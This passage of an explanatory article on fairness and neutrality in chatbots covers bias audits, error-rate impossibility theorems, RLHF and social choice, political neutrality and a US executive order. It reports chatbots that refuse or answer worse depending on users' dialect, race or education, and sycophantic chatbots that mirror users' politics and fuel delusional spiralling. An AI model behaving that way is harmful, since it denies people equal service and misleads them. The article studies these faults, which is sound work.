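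Most of the biographies were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that they tended towards caricature. Few people describe themselves before asking a science question, but a chatbot's memory can supply a similar profile without the user repeating it.

Haq and Saldías followed up this work by testing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, and almost never when the instruction was in African American English (AAE) or Singaporean English. Answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia reference text, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The study used one short instruction for each dialect, and the AAE one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so that wording may partly explain the result.

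Haq and Saldías did not vary education, so their study can't show whether newer models still serve less educated users worse. Writing style may still matter. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the school-grade level of a prompt's prose predicted the advice from every model on every task. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary about $254 lower for each extra grade level, so plainer writing was not a disadvantage in that case.

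### Differences that users want

Users sometimes need different answers to the same question. For example, tenants in different states may face different deadlines for the return of their deposits. The comparisons below separate such helpful tailoring from worse service.

| What changes | Example | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | Ohio law for a tenant in Ohio | No |
| Style | Shorter sentences for someone learning English | Not if the user wants them and the content is the same |
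| Assumed interests | Childcare projects for a woman who asks about "ECE" | Often, because the model has guessed from a stereotype |
| Accuracy | A wrong answer to the same science question | Yes |
| Access | Refusing one user a harmless fact that others receive | Yes |

Auditors can avoid most disputes by choosing questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on identity. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, left out symptoms for which a patient's sex or race would affect the advice. Open-ended tasks are harder to judge, because a woman who asks for a story might like a heroine or might wonder why every story has one. Refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Haq and Saldías's results show that a group that receives more answers may also receive more hostile ones.

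### Rare faults, large numbers and long conversations

If 0.1% of answers contained a harmful stereotype, a billion answers would include a million that did, and someone who sent ten requests a day would receive three or four a year. The number for any one person could be very different, because the rate varies by task and not every chatbot knows the user's name. The person would also struggle to spot the fault, because they would not have seen the answer that someone else received.

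Small audits often miss faults this rare. If a fault affects one in 1,000 pairs, an audit of 300 independent pairs has a 74% chance of finding nothing, which falls to 5% with 3,000 pairs. An average can also hide frequent faults, as it can with political slant. If half of Black users got salary advice $2,000 too high and the other half $2,000 too low, the average error would be zero.

An audit's result can also depend on which cue it uses. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, past conversations and direct statements of identity across nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, the race the model favoured clearly reversed between at least two cues. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result across cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result isn't necessarily right, and some of the gaps were close to zero, but an audit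 that used only names would not have shown the effect of dialect.

Real conversations combine these cues, and removing the name leaves the others in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity. Cues can also reinforce each other, as low education and limited English did in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment.

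A chatbot's earlier answers add to the unequal treatment. If it has advised a user named DeShawn to stay calm, and he later asks in the same conversation for a letter to his landlord, that advice is part of the model's input. The model may then draft a milder letter than it would have written for a user named Connor. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 can't detect this, because each conversation contains only a greeting with the user's name and a single request. An auditor would have to continue both users' conversations for many turns and compare the later answers.

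## Why definitions of fairness conflict

A company has to decide what equal treatment means before it can fix unequal treatment in its chatbot. Researchers have precise definitions of fairness for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to flag a message as coming from someone in crisis. In 2016 they proved that a realistic system can't satisfy three popular definitions at once if groups differ in how often the right answer is yes.

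Suppose a chatbot checks messages that mention despair and flags those whose writers seem to be at risk of suicide. A flag might bring up a helpline number or alert a member of staff. In this invented example, 50% of the younger users who send such messages are really in crisis, against 20% of the older users. An auditor could ask for any of these:

- Equal precision, or positive predictive value (PPV): of the people the chatbot flags, the same share in each group are in crisis. PPV = P(crisis | flag), where the bar means "given".
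- Equal false positive rates (FPR): of the people who are not in crisis, the chatbot flags the same share in each group. FPR = P(flag | no crisis).
- Equal false negative rates (FNR): of the people in crisis, the chatbot misses the same share in each group. FNR = P(no flag | crisis).

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked all three in an equation with the base rate p, which here is the share of a group that is in crisis. In a group of N people, Np are in crisis, and the chatbot correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the N(1 − p) people who are not in crisis gives

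FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates can match only if p/(1 − p) also matches, where p is the proportion of each group that is actually positive. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, while p/(1 − p) is 1 for younger users and 0.25 for older ones. The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), which is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for younger users and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for older ones.

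| Per 1,000 users | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Not in crisis | 500 | 800 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The chatbot is four times as likely to flag a younger user who is fine as an older user who is fine. The company could instead equalise a different pair of rates across the two age groups, but then the third rate would differ between them.

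| Equal in both groups | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR 20% | FPR 5% |
| FPR 20%, FNR 20% | PPV 80% | PPV 50% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR 80% | FNR 20% |

In the second row, older users get four times as many false alarms as in the first, and nobody benefits. The third row eliminates most false alarms for younger users, but the chatbot misses 400 of the 500 who are in crisis.

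There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all three criteria can hold together. They can also hold if prediction is perfect, with no false alarms and nobody missed. (In this yes-or-no version, having no false alarms at all would be enough, since a PPV of 1 makes every false positive rate zero.)

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) independently proved a similar result for systems that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. In this example, a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of being in crisis in every group. Among people in crisis, every group should have the same average score, and the same should hold among people who are not in crisis. Again, all three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced,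 so it also applies to human judges.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers addressed an argument about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

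In the data Chouldechova used, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White ones reoffended within two years. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White ones, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. With these figures, the equation gives a PPV of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for White ones, so both sides had described the tool correctly.

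The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. If the tool's precision and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because the tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. The base rates may also be skewed, because courts usually learn of reoffending through arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will be too high.

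### How much inequality to tolerate

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that two groups could have if each rate had to match only within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50%.

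Even the crisis example, with its 30-point difference, has a solution. If PPV were 90% for younger users and 85% for older ones, and FNR were 25% and 20% respectively, the false positive rates would be 8.3% and 3.5%, so no gap would exceed 5 points. But this requires a more precise detector than the original, and that detector would still be more than twice as likely to flag a younger user who was fine as an older user who was fine.

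A tolerance set in percentage points is especially lenient when the problem is rare. If only 1% of younger users and 0.5% of older users were in crisis, the original PPV and FNR would give false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. The rate for younger users would be double the rate for older users, but the gap of 0.1 percentage points would pass almost any such test.

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, which they used for 16 prediction tasks. For employment in New York, where the base rates of racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, they found a fair selection at every size they tried. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural candidates and 9% for urban ones, they found none. The search had access to the true outcomes, so its successes show that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them without those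 outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The two results are compatible because, with a tolerance of 5 points, base rates can differ by a fairly large amount and still count as "approximately equal".

### Choosing a criterion by its consequences

The action that follows a flag can help determine which criterion matters most. If the chatbot only displays a helpline number, a false alarm does little harm and a miss could lead to a death, so equal false negative rates deserve priority. Bell and colleagues also focus on false negatives where a system exists to offer help. If a flag sends the police to someone's home, false positives matter much more.

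Precision matters when staff have to act on the flags. If half the flags for older users were false, as in the second row of the table of trade-offs, staff might take those flags less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise argue that scores that mean different things in different groups give the decision-maker a reason to treat those groups differently.

This works well for a single, well-understood use, but less well if the same flag leads to a helpline number for one user and a police visit for another, or if the people affected disagree about which mistake is worse.

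### Fairness in open-ended answers

The equation applies only where a system makes a yes-or-no decision and someone can later check whether it was right. Most chatbot answers are not decisions of this kind. When a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord, for example, the reply cannot be a false positive, and there is no base rate.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that fairness between groups is hard even to define for a general-purpose language model. One difficulty is choosing the population on which to assess fairness. A court can test a risk tool on the defendants of one county, but people in many countries use the same language model to assess CVs, edit emails and ask about symptoms. The paper cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might serve. If a company equalised its crisis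 detector's error rates across groups of its current users and a school then adopted the detector, the mix of messages would change, and the error rates could become unequal again.

Which attributes a model should ignore also depends on the task. A bank may want it to disregard an applicant's sex, but sex can be essential to a medical question or to an email about tensions between men and women at work. Removing mentions of such attributes from the training text would also damage it. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice grew up in Portugal and so has an easy time on a trip to South America. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can't infer that she probably went to Brazil.

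Combining fair systems can also produce an unfair one, as Dwork and Ilvento pointed out in 2019. Suppose one model flags users in crisis and a second decides which of the flagged cases a counsellor sees. Tested alone, each model treats younger and older users equally, selecting half of those in crisis in each group. But if the two models select the same younger users and entirely different older users, half of the younger users in crisis reach a counsellor and none of the older ones do.

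These difficulties are practical and conceptual. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, so the "impossibility" in their title is not a theorem like the one about error rates. They make a good case that nobody could certify a general-purpose model as fair in all its uses. Audits can still find unfairness without a general definition, for example when a model refuses one user a harmless fact that it gives to another. An audit that finds no unfairness shows less, because it covers only the uses that the auditor tested. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend evaluations built around particular uses, and they want developers to share data on what people actually ask.

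### When raters' preferences form a circle

Developers face another conflict when they train a chatbot on the judgments of people who disagree. Suppose a user asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding. Three raters rank three replies: one that comforts the user, one that criticises them and one that asks for more details.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
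| Rater 1 | Comfort | Criticism | Question |
| Rater 2 | Criticism | Question | Comfort |
| Rater 3 | Question | Comfort | Criticism |

The raters prefer comfort to criticism by two votes to one, criticism to the question by two to one, and the question to comfort by two to one. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

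Reward-model scores cannot reproduce a cycle of preferences, and the best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three replies the same score. RLHF then leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the starting model determines how often the user gets comfort or criticism.

If three raters ranked three replies at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. A cycle becomes more likely as the number of replies grows, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that its probability approaches 1 under certain models of random preferences. Real raters agree much more than random ones, if only because nearly all of them dislike nonsense, so these figures don't show how often cycles occur in practice.

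### What Arrow's theorem implies for RLHF

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a general result about combining preferences. If there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and always meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking contains no cycles.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
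- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model with everyone's values while respecting democratic norms. Developers must indeed choose between imperfect rules, but the theorem doesn't make all rules equally bad, and a majority can still choose between two answers. The theorem also concerns complete rankings, whereas RLHF starts with pairwise comparisons and ends with probabilities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF.

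*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) says the usual solution is to give up independence. RLHF already does so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that an idealised reward model, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

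*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with colours. Three people prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Across all pairings, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest even though most people prefer blue to red. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win by 3 to 2.

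Red is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank blue last. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong, and that the impossibility disappears when the condition is suitably modified.

The result depends on which answers the raters happened to see, though, and that is a problem for a chatbot. A language model can easily produce ten paraphrases of one answer, and each counts as another option. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity. Unlike the idealised reward model, a real one can also rank an answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the same parameters determine every score. That finding shows only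 that such cases exist, not that they are common.

Another approach, known as a maximal lottery, chooses answers at random with carefully set probabilities. It would give each reply to the wedding question a one-third chance. In the colour example it would always pick blue, so a minority can still never get the answer it prefers. RLHF can similarly turn a 60/40 split among raters into nearly unanimous answers.

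Developers could instead train several reward models for groups with different views, or adapt the model to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours adapting to each user because no way of combining diverse preferences is value-neutral. Personalisation is not value-neutral either, and Halpern and colleagues note that it risks reinforcing what users already believe.

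### Keeping measures that conflict

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that researchers should keep conflicting measures of fairness, and of other contested ideals such as political neutrality, rather than look for a single correct one. People have different ideas of what is fair, and each measure captures only part of the concept. In the crisis example, reporting only PPV and FNR would make the chatbot look perfectly fair and hide the fourfold gap in false alarms.

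Using several measures also makes it harder to game any one of them. A company that had to equalise only false negative rates could set its chatbot to flag everybody, since it would then miss nobody in either group. False positive rates would be equal too, at 100%. Only precision would differ, at 50% for younger users and 20% for older ones.

Dai and Xiao also claim that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more robust. Much of their evidence comes from tasks such as image analysis, so it only weakly supports doing this with chatbots. They concede that the benefit for people with different values comes from having a variety of measures rather than from the inconsistency itself.

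They recommend that developers set an acceptable range for each measure and document the values behind it. This would let outsiders see which gaps a company had decided to accept. The company would still have to decide whether younger users should put up with more false alarms so that the chatbot misses fewer of those in crisis.

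## Why political neutrality can only be approximated

Political neutrality, like fairness, has several conflicting definitions. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They still want developers to approximate it, and describe eight ways to do so.

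### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that moderation is itself a political position, so a moderate answer isn't neutral. If one party wants to abolish the death penalty and another wants to keep it, a chatbot that recommends keeping it only for terrorists has taken a third position. They argue that silence isn't neutral either, because inaction helps whichever side is already stronger. Even choosing to be neutral expresses a commitment to tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject.

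Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Training data and raters bring political views into a model, sometimes unintentionally. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot that is neutral on average can still give slanted answers. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, because outsiders can't observe a developer's intentions or foresee all the consequences of an answer.

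### Neutral in what respect?

How much these arguments prove depends on what has to be neutral. The philosopher John Rawls, writing about the state, distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. As Dai and Xiao recount, he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life do well. The philosopher Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), adds neutrality of treatment, which means giving rival views equal help whatever the results. In his example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to form teams. The policy treats both sports equally, although only softball benefits.

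| Neutrality of | What it would require of a chatbot's developer | Is it achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Justify the rules for answers without any contested values | No, if tolerance counts as contested |
| Aim | Not try to help either side | Yes, but outsiders can't easily check |
| Effect | Leave neither side better off | No |
| Treatment | Give both sides equally good help | To a degree that outsiders can measure |

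The argument about silence is about its effects. A chatbot that declines to argue for either side still treats them equally, even if its silence happens to protect the existing law. The argument about moderation applies only to a chatbot that offers a compromise as its own view, because a chatbot can describe two positions without adopting one halfway between them. Biased data and raters make equal treatment difficult, but some models are more biased than others, and auditors can measure the bias with matched prompts like Anthropic's.

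Fisher and colleagues are right that neutrality rests on values, but Patten shows why this needn't undermine it. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway for a non-neutral reason, such as keeping Sweden's friendship. Similarly, a company might want a neutral chatbot because it values its users' freedom to make up their own minds. Fisher and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share underlying values such as tolerance. The word "impossible" in their title is therefore correct for neutrality of effect and for a procedure free of contested values, but too strong for neutrality of aim and treatment.

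### Degrees of neutrality and how to measure them

Fisher and colleagues base their practical proposals on a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Patten names Raz as a leading critic of the idea that the state should be neutral, but Raz's point about degree holds whether or not that idea is right. A chatbot that gives one side 45% of the space is closer to equal treatment than one that gives it 10%.

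Saying that one answer is more neutral than another requires a measure of neutrality, and different measures can give different results. For example, a chatbot could give both sides equal space but present weaker arguments for one of them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people on each side how much they approve of an answer. It defines an answer as neutral if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if the two sides' approval is as close as possible among the answers that meet this first condition. A refusal that both sides disliked equally would fail the first condition, because both would prefer another answer.

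They tested the idea on 20 American disputes about values, such as gun control and school vouchers, using questions from Reddit. The 7,434 people who rated the answers did not know which model had written them. The table shows average approval for answers by GPT 5.4, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
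| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side rated the two-sided answer only 0.06 lower than an answer written entirely for them. The two-sided answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for the one-sided one. Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

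Approval from both sides is a better test of neutrality than a developer's own sense of balance, and it doesn't require every issue to fit on a left–right scale. But both sides may approve of an answer that is wrong or that ignores a third group.

### Four ways to answer one question

The first four of Fisher and colleagues' approximations apply to single answers. Suppose a user asks, "Should our state abolish the death penalty?"

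| Approximation | Possible answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss political questions." | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | "Virginia abolished the death penalty in 2021." | The question goes unanswered, and the fact may look like a hint |
| Reasonable pluralism | "Opponents say that courts sometimes convict innocent people and that the state should never kill. Supporters say that some murderers deserve to die and that victims' families deserve justice." | Someone has to choose which views count as reasonable |
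| Output transparency | "Yes, because courts can't undo an execution. This answer takes the abolitionist side." | The answer may still sway the user |

Refusal is neutral only if the chatbot applies it evenly. A chatbot that refuses to defend the death penalty but readily attacks it is biased, even though each refusal looks neutral on its own. Refusals can also be easy to overcome. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025. Most chatbots that declined a question answered it after one or two reminders to pick an option, though Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused.

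Listing both sides can be nearly as unhelpful as refusing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term "verdict avoidance" for long answers that list facts for each side and conclude only that the matter is still debated. It recommends combining the facts into a meaningful assessment. On the death penalty, a chatbot could assess the evidence on whether executions deter murder, but it would be taking a side if it judged whether murderers deserve to die. It could also explain what the choice depends on, such as how much risk of executing an innocent person the user would accept.

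Labelling an answer as biased does not remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence the political decisions even of people who know about the bias.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree for choosing among the four. A question about where to vote gets a direct answer, as does one whose answer almost nobody disputes, such as whether slavery should exist. A question with a few common positions gets reasonable pluralism, and a request to argue from a particular viewpoint gets a labelled answer.

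In early 2025 they checked how often models followed the tree. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of 150 political opinion questions, as the tree recommended. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on 20.8%, and Llama 3.3 on 8.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite error on 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, presenting several viewpoints where the tree recommended a direct answer.

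These models are long out of date, and the scoring had weaknesses. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and two people checked only 15 from each set of questions, with 75% agreement. The categories also overlap. An answer that endorses a human right takes a side, so GPT-4o could have classified it as either direct or biased.

### Neutral systems and a neutral market

Three more approximations concern how a chatbot behaves across many conversations. Under *uniform neutrality*, it gives the same answer whatever it knows about the user and treats comparable subjects alike, for instance by describing Donald Trump and Barack Obama in a similar tone. This would remove the shift towards the user's party that the Princeton researchers found when ChatGPT's memory was on. But a chatbot that gave everybody the abolitionist case would also be uniform, and one that ignored the user's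 priorities would be little help to someone choosing a candidate.

*Reflective neutrality* is almost the opposite, because the chatbot adopts each user's politics. Supporters of the death penalty would mostly read reasons to keep it, and opponents reasons to abolish it. The name comes from a technique in which therapists stay neutral by repeating a patient's thought back to them, but a chatbot would usually add new arguments for the user's view. This approach is closer to the perspective sycophancy that Jain and colleagues measured than to neutrality.

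*System transparency* means publishing a chatbot's biases and where they come from. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would, for example, show economic and social leanings separately, with different labels for different countries. They admit that deciding what goes on the label is a political choice. A government could abuse the label by making companies report how much a model supports the current leader.

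Their last approximation, *neutrality through diversity*, is to have many different chatbots, each with its own slant. They define it as variance in the chatbots' answers above some threshold, but variance doesn't measure balance. Suppose ten chatbots answer on a scale from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right). Nine at −1 and one at +4 have the same variance (2.25) as five at −1.5 and five at +1.5. The definition also leaves out how many people use each chatbot. Chatbots with few users could do little to offset a slant in one as widely used as ChatGPT, and people might pick the ones that matched their politics.

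It is also hard to give a chatbot a consistent ideology. Gab's Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots in Brookings' tests, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently when asked each one three times. The Washington Post later found that Arya gave mostly left-leaning arguments when answering in its own words. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's company Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes.

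### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment suits disputes about values, but it can mislead on questions of fact. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined articles about global warming in leading American newspapers. About half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural causes alone could explain it, although climate scientists had largely accepted the human contribution. A chatbot that gave every claim equal space would repeat this mistake.

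Many political questions mix facts and values. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, and in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not be used to answer it. A chatbot should therefore describe the evidence as inconclusive. If better studies showed that executions deter nobody, it should say so and stop listing deterrence as a good argument for the death penalty. It should still explain the view that some murderers deserve to die, which doesn't depend on deterrence. Supporters would then have one fewer argument, but the chatbot would have held both sides to the same standard of evidence.

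The harder problem is deciding when a question is settled. One step in Fisher and colleagues' decision tree is to judge whether the facts are contested, and they acknowledge that people will interpret this differently for a question such as whether humans cause climate change. If political disagreement is enough to make the facts contested, a party can reopen any question by denying them. If the test is expert agreement, someone has to choose the experts, who may be wrong or share a political outlook. In practice, the company that runs the chatbot decides. It could make its decisions easier to challenge by publishing its criteria and linking to the evidence, though this wouldn't satisfy people who distrust the institutions that produced that evidence.

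Neutrality also has moral limits. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) warns that giving all opinions an equal chance to flourish could extend to defences of Nazism, in breach of human rights. Patten reaches a similar limit by arguing that neutrality is meant to give people a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so it doesn't protect views that would deny others that opportunity. This principle excludes support for slavery and Nazism, but it can't settle abortion, because the two sides disagree about whose rights are at stake.

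Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing disputes about policy, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that answers that must satisfy both sides will also tend to be accurate, because each side would object to the other's falsehoods. They haven't tested this, and it would fail wherever both sides believed the same falsehood.

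### Does training for truthfulness shift political slant?

A developer may be unable to adjust accuracy and political slant separately. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and claims drawn from Wikipedia, and trained language models of three sizes on each. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic.

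In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. The left-leaning statements did best on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes and the death penalty, the gap was very small or the right-leaning statements scored higher.

The cause is unclear. The researchers removed the few training examples with political content (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others), so those examples can't explain the result. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style, such as using fewer negative words. A simple program that used only short sequences of words reproduced the slant on one of the four datasets but not on the other three.

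The experiment doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. Many of the political statements expressed values, which a test of factual accuracy can't rank. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have written more convincing ones for the left. The reward models may also have learned during pretraining to associate certain political positions with reliable sources. The study did not use the reward models to train a chatbot, so the effect on actual answers is unknown. Still, the result gives developers a reason to measure slant again after any training meant to improve accuracy.

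### The US order on "woke AI"

American law now asks for truthfulness and neutrality together. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. As the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
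- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The rule for developers prohibits only intentional bias. A slant that entered unnoticed during pretraining wouldn't break it, though the model might still fail the broader requirement to be a neutral tool. The exception for judgments that users can see resembles Fisher and colleagues' transparency approximations.

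Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing documents like the system prompt, specifications and test results. Under the order, officials must avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where practicable. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

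Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. On 11 December 2025, he gave agencies detailed instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for information such as the results of political bias tests, details of content filters, and any changes the developer made to comply with another country's rules.

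The memo sets no score that a model must reach. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply its principles to those systems where practicable. In May 2026 guidance, the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

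Supporters of Trump's executive order on "woke" AI argue that a government shouldn't pay for models that distort facts. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate private models, and it applies only to what agencies buy. At the signing, Trump said Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

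Critics doubt that the order is neutral. Brookings objects to its broad account of ideological bias, which includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and warns against embedding conservative values in the name of neutrality. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had said DEI was the order's main target. The order's only example of dogma is one side's ideology, which makes uneven enforcement more likely even if the principle covers every ideology. Vought's memo restates the principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the text more even-handed, but a memo can't amend the order.

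The two principles can also conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks whether American employers discriminate by race. An accurate answer might mention Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, in which employers favoured résumés with White-sounding names. Supporters of the order could call this factual information, which the truth-seeking principle protects, while an official who objected to any mention of systemic racism might call it ideology. Neither the order nor the memo defines an ideological judgment, so the agency that bought the model would have to decide whether the answer broke the contract.

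## Mathematical models of a user talking to an agreeable chatbot

In delusional spiralling, long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed that he lived in a false universe. Causing such an episode in an experiment would be unethical, so several research teams have modelled it mathematically. Their results concern what users come to believe, but most of the users are simulated.

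Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational user. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so seven times in ten, and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
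2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of the facts.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an opinion by how much likelier the new evidence would be if that opinion were true.

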